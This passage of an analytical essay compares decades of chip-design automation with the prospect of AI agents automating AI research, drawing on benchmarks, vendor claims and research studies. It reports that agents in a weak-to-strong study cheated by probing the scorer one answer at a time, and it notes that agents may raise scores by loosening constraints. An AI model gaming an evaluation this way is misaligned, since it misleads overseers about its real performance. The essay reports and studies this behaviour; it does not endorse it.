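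We can't infer much about AI's part in the research from how quickly AI systems improve. Anthropic points out that the length of tasks they can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But another note by METR (2026) explains that people and computing power also contributed, and that their effects are hard to subtract. The acceleration also shows up only once a new model exists, some time after the work that caused it.

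Independent access has not settled the question for outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it.

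### Why a bottleneck may not last

Coding was itself a bottleneck in 2024, when the researchers Owen interviewed spent much more time on it than on planning. By 2026, agents were writing most of Anthropic's code, and review had become the bottleneck because it could not keep up with the extra code. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes, so this bottleneck may move too.

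OpenAI describes one bottleneck that has already eased. Its researchers used to ask other teams for help with broken experiments, and some of those teams held regular office hours. As agents became good at troubleshooting, fewer people came, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

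Research can speed up even when a bottleneck lasts. If people keep choosing the directions while agents do everything else, each person can direct far more work than before. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automates all of it.

Still, some bottlenecks may last. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important limits on progress. It says computing power may matter more too. Anyone who predicted in the 1990s that people would still be writing chip specifications and RTL twenty years later would have been right. To make the same prediction about AI research, we need a reason to think that agents will stay bad at the remaining stages, because the figures from 2026 show only that people were still doing them.

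## Why design tools left judgment to people, and what general AI models change

For decades, chip design tools could work only on problems that someone had stated exactly. Deciding what to build was never a problem of that kind, so people kept doing it. AI models that read ordinary prose don't need exact problem statements, and chip companies now use them alongside the older tools. Because the work is the same and only the tool is new, chip design is a good place to test why people kept the stages that require judgment.

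### What a classic tool needs

A classic design tool needs a formal input, a measurable objective and a checker. A formal input has one exact meaning. A measurable objective lets the software calculate which of two designs is better. A checker tests whether a result is acceptable, so people don't have to trust the program that produced it.

Synthesis has all three: RTL has an exact meaning, software can calculate area, speed and power, and a proof can confirm the result. The tool can therefore run overnight without human input. Layout starts from an exact netlist, optimizes for short wires and signals that arrive on time, and ends with automatic checks against the foundry's rules.

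Suppose a manager asks for a processor that will suit the language models of three years from now. A synthesis tool can't read the request. Even if it could, it couldn't calculate how much extra cost a 10% gain in speed is worth. The only complete check is to build the chip and see whether customers buy it. Most of the work left to people lacks at least one of the three conditions.

| Work | Formal input | Measurable objective | Checker |
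|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No, mostly prose | No agreed measure of a good product | Sales, years later |
| Architecture | Partly, as rough models | Simulated speed on programs that people choose | Simulators, which are approximate |
| Writing RTL | No, starts from prose | Partly: area and speed, but also readability and reuse | Tests and proofs that cover part of the behaviour |
| Synthesis | RTL | Area, speed and power | Proof that netlist and RTL match |
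| Layout | Netlist | Wire length, timing and power | Foundry rules and comparison with the netlist |
| Decision to tape out | Reports from the tools | No agreed price for the remaining risk | First silicon |

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* gives a similar history, in which decades of automation came from algorithms aimed at particular synthesis and layout tasks.

The gaps in the table have different causes. Formal input was needed because of limits in the software, and a tool that reads English removes much of that need. Objectives are missing because of the task itself, since nobody can calculate the best trade-off until someone has said what they want. Checkers are missing for both reasons. Better tools can test more of a design before manufacture, but they can't observe next year's customers.

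### Sign-off and architecture were already partly automatic

The older tools did help with the judgment stages. At sign-off, they do nearly all of the calculation, which nobody could do by hand on a large chip. A timing tool adds up the delays along the paths through the circuit and reports the slack, which is the time allowed minus the time the signal takes. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a signal needs 1,030, the slack is −30 and the signal arrives too late. A design-rule checker measures the shapes in the layout and reports, for example, every pair of wires that are closer together than the foundry allows.

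People decide what to do about the −30. They can redesign the path, run the whole chip about 3% more slowly, or show that the path never matters in real use and tell the tool to ignore it. Before the analysis, they also choose the temperatures and voltages the chip has to work at and how much safety margin to leave. So at sign-off, people still set the criteria, grant the exceptions and decide whether to tape out.

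Design tools also automated some architectural decisions. High-level synthesis turns an algorithm in a language such as C++ into RTL. For an algorithm that multiplies 64 pairs of numbers and adds the results, the tool could build one multiplier and use it 64 times, build 64 and use them all at once, or settle on something in between. The engineer sets a target for speed or area, and the tool works out a structure that meets it. But the tool organises one block at a time, and a person has to supply the algorithm.

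Another example is design-space search, in which software tries many combinations of settings and keeps the best. Synopsys, one of the largest makers of design tools, deployed a search tool called DSO.ai in 2018, according to its *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained*. Customers have since used it in more than 100 production tape-outs. Tom's Hardware repeats Synopsys' claims that the tool more than triples productivity and reduces power by up to 25%. Architects can search in the same way, using software to simulate hundreds of combinations of memory sizes and connection widths. Their choice of test programs then largely determines what counts as a good processor.

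Tools were therefore already taking over work from people before general AI models arrived. Igor Markov points out that logic synthesis once seemed too abstract to automate. It became possible only after somebody found an exact way to state the problem, and general models can now do some of that formalising. Markov's example is the network of metal that carries power across a chip. Engineers sometimes describe its geometry in words, and turning that description into a form a tool could use took a couple of days by hand. With AI it takes a couple of hours, although people still need to check the output.

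Besides formalising, AI agents can now read a specification, change code and run the design tools themselves. *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D*, by Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, contrasts these agents with earlier machine learning, which handled narrow prediction or optimisation problems inside a tool.

### OpenAI's models on commercial chips

The best-known test so far is in OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), which covers work on the company's own chip and on products of AMD, a large processor designer. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), gives the main results. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models), improving the power, performance and area of already highly optimised designs by up to 14%.

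OpenAI says this took less than five months and matched the progress that normally takes about a year. That would make the work at least 2.4 times as fast as usual, although the one-year figure is OpenAI's estimate, not a measurement. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent to manufacture, and put others into production files for later versions. It also confirmed smaller gains, below 10%, in blocks of its next flagship CPU.

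This task came close to meeting all three conditions for classic automation. The existing RTL specified exactly what each block did. The two companies had agreed to improve power, performance and area, so the models did not have to decide what the GPU was for, and AMD decided which changes to adopt. Established software also handles the checks at this stage. Synthesis and layout tools calculate area, timing and power, while simulators and formal tools look for changes in behaviour. For example, AMD used formal, simulation and low-power tools from Synopsys on its MI455X processor, according to Synopsys (2026).

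The 14% comes from design data. The chips had only just gone to manufacture, so nobody could yet have measured the gain in finished chips. It is also the best result for any single block. If that block filled a tenth of the chip, shrinking it by 14% would shrink the whole chip by only 1.4%.

In early 2025, OpenAI began using GPT-4o, now an old model, on the design of Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut the cell area of the unit that processes lists of numbers by about 13% and the matrix unit's by about 10%. 凤凰网 reports that engineers confirmed the improvements while testing the finished chips.

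One change to Jalapeño shows that these models can make a kind of design decision that engineers used to make before synthesis began. A redesigned multiplier used about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A synthesis tool normally keeps the cycle-by-cycle behaviour in the RTL, so it would have left the multiplier at two cycles.

When OpenAI (2026) announced its Jalapeño chip in June, it said its models had sped up the work, which took nine months from design to production. That is fast, but OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom, an experienced chip company, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from AI.

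Researchers at Berkeley have tried a similar method on an architecture problem. A processor has a small, fast memory called a cache and needs a rule for what to discard when it is full. In two days, their system, ArchAgent, wrote a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% in processing speed on recordings of Google's workloads. On an older, heavily studied set of test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

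Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, called this a "first sign of life" for models that design new logic instead of adjusting existing settings. But Karandikar told Tom's Hardware that people still supply a lot of guidance, including new ideas, while the model works out the details. The cache is also unusually convenient for this work, because a simulator can score every proposed rule.

### Designing a chip from a specification

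Improving a block that already works is easier than designing one from scratch. In July 2026, Deng, Chen and colleagues, in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, still considered it unclear whether general coding agents, with or without extra instructions about chip design, could reliably turn even finished RTL into a layout. A benchmark released that November starts one step earlier, from the specification.

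*IC-Atlas* (Ngai Wong, 2026) describes a benchmark with 24 digital tasks and 9 analog ones (analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as those from a microphone). An agent has to choose a structure for the circuit and produce a complete layout. Separate programs then test whether the circuit works and obeys the physical rules. They also analyse the timing and power of digital circuits after layout, and simulate analog circuits with the unwanted electrical effects of the layout included.

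Across 396 runs of six agents, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. The totals are consistent with each agent attempting each task twice, which would mean 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs succeeded. The successful runs often greatly improved the design's architecture and layout.

The failures had several causes. Agents gave too little weight to how a choice at one stage affects the others. For example, sharing one arithmetic unit between two parts of a circuit saves area, but it may require long wires that delay signals. Agents also lost valid designs, or gains they had already made, while looking for further improvements. They also had trouble repairing faults even after a diagnosis.

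Losing a valid design looks like the easiest of these to prevent, since a simple script could save every version that passes. The benchmark's efficiency measure adds up the best verified quality over a run, so early improvements count for more, and then reduces the score according to how often the agent's intermediate designs failed. An agent that finds a good design quickly but keeps breaking it would therefore score below an equally quick agent that keeps its design valid.

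The other two problems seem more a matter of engineering skill. In *IC-Atlas* the agents had a written goal and an exact test of the result, so vague instructions can't explain the low success rates. Agents can therefore fail for lack of competence even at work that meets the conditions of the chip precedent, though such failures may become less common as models improve. ChipOmni's small processor, which passed its physical checks without human help, shows that a complete design is possible, while *IC-Atlas* gives a better idea of how often agents succeed.

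Two studies of how agents arrange the blocks on a chip reach very different results. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026) measures routing overflow, the amount by which wires exceed the space available for them. An engineer's layout had an overflow of 142, while layouts by Nova-SI, a specialised agent system, averaged 17,563 and those by GPT-6 Astra averaged 281,748. Nova-SI's wires were only about 8% longer in total than the engineer's, so its main problem was crowding. These averages exclude layouts that failed a geometry check, so they overstate how well the agents did.

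*Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) describes an agent that did better than people at placing macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Ordinary software can produce a legal placement, but experts usually refine it. The agent combined a model that understands images with written rules from experts, such as lining macros up and placing them against the edge of the chip. The table gives the results for two processor designs.

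| Placement by | Worst delay past the deadline, first design (ps) | Worst delay past the deadline, second design (ps) | Total wire, first design (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 88 | 97 | 4,681 |
| Commercial tool 1 | 154 | 144 | 4,057 |
| Commercial tool 2 | 144 | 182 | 3,994 |
| Agent | 81 | 88 | 4,424 |

The agent had the best timing on both designs, although the commercial tools used less wire and no method met the timing target. Ghose and colleagues used an academic 45-nanometre process, which is far behind what current factories use, while the floorplanning study used an industrial design. The contrast suggests that agents can use expert judgment once someone has written it down, but struggle at industrial scale. Because the systems, designs and measures all differed, the comparison can't separate the effect of written-down judgment from the effect of scale.

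Starting from a correct design also seems to help. In one part of *AIChipBench* (2026), agents receive a working accelerator for a small language model and try to make it faster or more efficient. Depending on the agent and the model, 65 to 87% of the routed designs met the target clock speed. A good chip has to meet other requirements too, so these figures are not directly comparable with the success rates in *IC-Atlas*.

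### What vendors mean by autonomous

Companies that sell design tools describe their new agents in much bolder terms. At an industry conference in July 2026, Synopsys presented what it called a fully autonomous verification agent and claimed that it produced checked RTL up to 50 times faster. In *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, Burke (2026) concluded that all three major vendors had moved from tools that assist with tasks to agents that work alone for long periods.

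"Up to" describes the best case. If verification takes 60% of the design cycle and the agent makes all of it 50 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that the whole cycle would run about 2.4 times as fast. That would still be a large gain, but customers would have to confirm it in real projects.

Cadence, the main rival of Synopsys, sells an agent called ChipStack. The Chinese-language newsletter siliconpress describes it as coordinating several "virtual engineers". From a high-level specification, it generates RTL, a test plan and tests, then runs the tests and tries to correct any errors. This covers much of the work that older tools left to people because the work started from a description written in prose.

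The automation that Synopsys describes does not include choosing the specification. In a Computex keynote, Thomas Andersen of Synopsys described a future in which engineers define the intent and agents carry it out across the whole design flow, according to Futurum Group's *Cadence and Synopsys Accelerate Agentic EDA Race at Computex*. Synopsys calls its design and verification workflow "L4", a high level of autonomy. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* still listed L4 chip design as a future goal in December 2025. The technology may have advanced quickly since then, or Synopsys may be using a looser definition.

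The agents also depend on the software they are supposed to replace. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the vendors have different ideas of autonomy but that all their agents "answer to older tools". An agent can propose a circuit, but a simulator, a timing tool or a design-rule checker still determines whether it passes. This arrangement is sensible, and it means that tools from forty years of classic automation now supply the checks that make agents useful.

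There is little independent evidence on how well the commercial agents work. Synopsys planned to release Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, to all customers only by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys promotes its agent teams as a way to make engineers more productive, which is a more modest aim than replacing them.

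NVIDIA and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI for chip design, released their own benchmark in October. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. That score is hard to reconcile with a broad claim of autonomy, though ChipAgents made the test hard on purpose, so agents may still be useful for ordinary work.

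### Vague goals and costly checks

Markov warns that anyone who hands a model the whole job without defining the "best" chip will end up playing "whack-a-mole". Each correction reveals another requirement that nobody had written down. An engineer might ask for the fastest chip and get one that overheats. If the engineer then limits power, the next design might be too expensive, and if they limit cost too, the one after that might have too little memory.

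A more capable agent would solve part of this problem. A good human architect given the same request would know that chips must not overheat, look up what the last product cost and ask about the rest. An agent with access to the company's documents could do the same. It could also show the managers several rough designs, which may help them work out what they want. But if the managers disagree about whether to aim for low cost or high speed, neither the architect nor the agent can find the answer in a document.

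Markov also questions whether success on a few examples carries over to new ones. He is nevertheless optimistic about agents that manage the design process, for example by recognising that a long run will fail and restarting it. Such decisions take experience, but later results show whether they were right, so an agent can learn to make them more easily than it can learn what a company wants.

Ghose and colleagues look at the engineers who develop the design tools. Their job is closer to AI research than ordinary chip design is, because they have to come up with an idea, write the code, run experiments and decide whether the idea worked. Agents have already improved parts of OpenROAD, an open-source layout tool, and the new versions produced layouts with shorter wires. But no agent does the whole job, and Ghose and colleagues list six capabilities that no agent yet combines.

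The first is a way to balance the accuracy of a test against its cost. A full layout run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so an agent would need to start with quick checks and save the full run for promising candidates. Like people who plan experiments, it would have to decide which measurement gives the most useful information for the money.

The second is a better way to score results. Chip design has unusually good checkers, but the field still has trouble stating its objective. A layout program can finish normally and produce an unusable chip. Ghose and colleagues want the scoring to put hard requirements first, then quality, and the cost of computing last. Otherwise an agent may learn to raise its score by loosening a constraint or worsening something that nobody measures.

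The third is stronger verification of the code that agents write for the tools. A change can compile, pass its tests and improve the layout, yet introduce a memory error that appears only later. In one of the systems, the agent writes a property that some of its changes must satisfy, and a proof program rejects any of those changes that fail. This works for narrow numerical properties, but many hazards are harder to state.

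The other three concern how the agents work over time and with each other. The agents need to remember failed ideas and the evidence behind earlier conclusions for months, not just for a single run. They also need a system that coordinates the agents writing algorithms with those placing blocks and running the tools. Finally, they need direct access to information that is hard to extract from today's design tools because it sits in logs written for people.

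Ghose and colleagues conjecture that these gaps in the surrounding systems now hold back progress more than the models' limited ability does. The *IC-Atlas* results support this only in part. Better records would stop agents from losing valid designs, but would not by themselves enable an agent to repair a fault or foresee how one stage affects another. If the conjecture is right, automation could still advance a lot even if model development paused, because engineers could build most of the missing parts with ordinary software.

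### How much of the old boundary came from the tools

People kept some chip design work mainly because older software could not read prose or sketches. This work includes writing RTL from a prose description, drafting tests, and turning a sketch of a power network into exact geometry. Agents now attempt all three, with uneven results. How long people kept this work is therefore a poor guide to how long they will keep the corresponding work in AI research.

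Choosing goals is different, because it stays difficult however good the tool is. An agent could forecast the profit from a cheap chip and from a fast one, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept and how many years of profit to count. The tape-out decision is partly a choice of this kind, since it depends on how much money the company is prepared to lose.

But a stage can get much faster even if people still make the decisions. NVIDIA's Bill Dally dreams of telling an AI model to design a new GPU and going skiing for a couple of days while it works, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Dally would still specify what the GPU should be, and NVIDIA is some way from this goal. Suppose a specification now takes 12 weeks, with 11 spent gathering information and drafting options and one spent choosing between them. If agents did the first part in a day, people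 could still make the choice and finish in little more than a week.

Anyone relying on the precedent has to explain why the human part of the judgment stages must take a long time, not just show that people have a role in them. Forty years of chip design can't provide that explanation for goal-setting, because until recently no tool could do the reading and drafting that surround choosing a goal. They also can't show how long agents will keep failing to coordinate a whole design, because the older tools never attempted it.

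## Choosing research problems and experiments

Specification and architecture are two of the stages that stayed slow in chip design. Their counterparts in AI research are choosing research questions and designing experiments, which could become fast if AI agents can do them.

Researchers choose problems and experiments on different scales. A team might first decide that making a language model better at mathematics is worth the effort, then plan a series of experiments, perhaps on the mixture of training data. When a training run crashes or produces an odd score, someone has to decide what to look at next. *TastyBench*, a 2025 LessWrong post on measuring research taste, uses the term "tactical taste" for knowing how to make progress on a problem that someone has already chosen. There is now good evidence about how well AI systems do this, but much less about how well they choose the problems.

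### The next step

Anthropic tested the smallest of these decisions on early 2026 records of its own researchers' work with Claude. The records covered open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that held up the investigation, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

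The test used only moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic also ran it on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

How often a model would win over a normal week depends on how common detours are. Suppose that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and that the model wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong moves. If one decision in ten is a detour, the model would win about 24% of the time overall. It would win half the time only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. This estimate is a little unfair to the model, which may often have suggested the same strong move as the researcher and so couldn't have done better.

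The judge also had evidence only of where the researcher's choice had led. Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a detour too. However, the judge did not simply prefer ideas from AI, because then the models would have won more often against the strong moves.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins in five months. Claude may already be useful for a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its advice would abandon many good decisions to avoid a few bad ones.

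### Designing a series of experiments

A research project needs a series of such decisions, and each result affects the next decision. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models make them when someone else has set the problem. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts.

The tasks are secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. It provides about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from which the researcher has to select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so one of the researcher's many decisions is how often to repeat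 the Zulu.

The model being tested describes each experiment in words to a coding agent, which writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. The 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, used the same coding agent and had the same budget of 40 hours of processor time. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

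Jaffe and Sherburn define skill at this work as efficiency with experiment compute. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that takes the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and results vary widely between them. An attempt cost about $280 on average for Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 for an expert.

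Forethought asked the five people it interviewed in 2024 whether anyone could choose experiments much better than good researchers already do, and they disagreed. One thought that many people were already excellent at it and that noise in the results limited any further gain. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI system that picked those more often could gain a lot. *TasteVal* has since supported the second view, at least for small experiments with a clear score.

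The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores after the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the time models need to match an expert's result is falling quickly, while their ability to exceed it is improving more slowly.

The clear score also helps a lot. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a "messy" version in which the model was told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts might also have done worse on the messy version, which they never tried. Opus 5.0 usually built its own test, often from public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data. A human researcher without a ready-made measure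 would have to do much the same.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the more efficient attempts combined published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either: 72% of their submissions combined published methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed a known component. Models can therefore do well on the benchmark without inventing anything, but it can't show how they compare with people on problems that need a new idea.

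People were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any later gain smaller than that variation. Claude rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely gave up on an idea halfway.

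Some of these habits may be easy to change. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down predictions in advance, list the results that would make it stop, and read more widely. It became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost about 50% more, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true efficiency gain could be zero.

### Predicting which ideas will work

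A team that can predict which ideas will fail doesn't need to run experiments on them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks.

Ordinary models were poor at this. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and even models built for long reasoning did little better. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

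They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 difficult pairs about language models. The system got 29 right, while majority votes among five experts got 22, which is no better than chance even though the pairs were in their own field. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' total to 27, close to the system's. The experts spent only nine minutes on each prediction, so they might have done better with more time.

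The training matters more for the chip comparison than the contest with the experts, because the model learned to recognise good ideas from past results, without anyone writing down rules. What it learned also helped with 35 unpublished ideas, where the system was right 63.6% of the time. The starting model mattered too, since the same training raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, with training data from public leaderboards.

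Predicting an exact score is harder than picking a winner. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the results of 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*. The best forecasts closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score would stay the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90% of that gap in about 2030. So for some years, agents will probably still have to run many experiments to learn their results.

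### A whole research project

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the entire open problem of how to train a strong AI model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the teacher's answers recovers three quarters of the gap.

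Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found. Some of the successful methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The contest favored the agents. The people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to look for new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and some used this to cheat, for example by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

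The results carried over only partly to other work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried just one of the top methods, in a simple form, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect a better attempt might have worked. But agents that search for whatever raises a score on two small models will naturally find tricks that depend on those models.

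People also made the most important choices in advance. They picked the problem because it had a single objective score, and they designed the score. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. These directions were vague, but they helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 70% of the gap, still almost three times what the people had managed. Agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that planned their own work.

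Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much taste if they can test enough ideas. That is plausible when tests are quick, as in this study, where each training run took less than two hours. Design-space search for chips also relies on quick tests. Trying many ideas would not help much if only a three-month training run could settle a choice. The agents' ideas also have to be worth testing, and the score has to measure the right thing.

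*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has the same division of labour. Agents found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery, but public benchmarks already defined what counted as success. The April study leads the newsletter Import AI (2026) to the question of when AI systems will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

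### Choosing the problem

Nobody has published a good test of whether AI systems can choose important problems in AI research. *TasteVal* doesn't cover problem choice. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, but that doesn't show whether its agents could.

In AI research, the closest test of choosing problems is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). *TASTE* asks models which of two AI safety proposals is better and compares their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Most models did little better than chance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions, a comparison that is more like choosing a problem.

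Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard, though. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident and saw a clear difference. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the experts could be wrong, as experts often were when they predicted results for Wen and Si. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used few tokens and had no web search.

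In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. They usually preferred the 2026 models' study designs to Snyder's, but mostly preferred Snyder's questions. This looks like the boundary in chip design between working out a structure and deciding what to build. However, the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good, so it is hard to say how the models' questions would have had to differ to be preferred.

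Researchers are divided about whether AI can learn this skill. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought producing ideas was easy and the main difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

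One doctoral student in the study doubted that language models of the time could come up with ideas that change a field. Such ideas are rare, and often nobody can tell in advance that they are important. The student argued that models tend to learn what is typical, while the most valuable ideas are exceptions. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, arguing that much of AI research is a huge search through possible settings, which computers can do. People at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the 2026 results described here, so some of these views may have changed.

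Anthropic gives the simplest case for expecting AI to learn taste. Models used to be bad at explaining why a joke is funny and then became good at it, so they may acquire taste too. But Anthropic also considers the possibility that more computing power and data will never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

The disagreement depends largely on feedback. A model can learn to choose experiments because results arrive within hours, and it can learn to predict which ideas will work because thousands of papers report what happened. But it may take years to see whether a problem was a good choice, and nobody finds out where the problems the team turned down would have led. So models will probably take longer to learn to choose problems than to design experiments. They could still learn something from the history of the field, as GPT-4.1 did from old papers.

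Many problems inside an AI company are also less vague than the goals of a chip project. If the company wants a model that makes fewer errors for the same training cost, choosing between two research problems mostly means predicting which will reduce errors more, and agents can get better at such predictions. Choosing between building a better coding model and a better medical one is different, because it depends on what the company wants.

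Great ideas may also matter less to the usual pace of research than the sceptics assume. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents can now do much of this work. The argument is weaker over the long term, because a field that stopped producing new ideas would eventually run out of things to improve.

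### The 100-week project again

In the earlier example, agents made implementation ten times faster and cut the project from 100 weeks to 64. The table shows what could happen if they also take over choosing and designing, which took 20 weeks.

| Who chooses and designs | Choosing and designing (weeks) | Implementing | Checking | Waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 64 | 1.6 |
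| Agents, ten times faster | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 46 | 2.2 |
| People choose the problem, agents do the rest | 5.6 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 49.6 | 2.0 |
| Agents, but with poor choices | 2 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 68 | 1.5 |
| Agents, with better choices | 2 | 4 | 20 | 8.7 | 34.7 | 2.9 |

The third row assumes that people spend four of the original 20 weeks choosing the problem. Leaving that choice to them adds only 3.6 weeks to the project.

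The quality of the choices matters more than their speed. In the fourth row, the agents choose quickly but need 50% more experiments to reach the same result, so the project takes longer than when people chose. The agents break even at about 40% more experiments. In the last row, the agents are as efficient as Opus 5.5 was in *TasteVal*, so the experiments' running time falls by a factor of 2.3. That assumes a result from tasks with one processor and a clear score also holds for a real project, which nobody has shown.

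If the agents choose ten times faster than people and just as well, the project takes 46 weeks, including 40 weeks of checking and waiting.

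## Checking results and approving the next step

When agents do the choosing and implementing, checking still takes 20 of the remaining 46 weeks. Chip designers also spend a lot of time on checks, because mistakes in silicon are expensive. Whether AI research needs the same caution depends on how serious its mistakes are and how easy they are to find.

### What a mistake costs

A bug that engineers find before tape-out takes some extra work to fix. After tape-out, the same bug can require a new set of masks and another three to four months of fabrication. Wong and colleagues write that in the current rush to build AI chips, even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. Chip companies therefore let engineers change frozen RTL only through a formal process, and the engineers must then verify the design again.

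Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told an investor conference that he expects the first version of a chip to go into production. Engineers who need a second version keep their jobs, but anyone who needs more gets fired, according to *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026). Nenni notes that such pressure could also discourage engineers from trying bold ideas.

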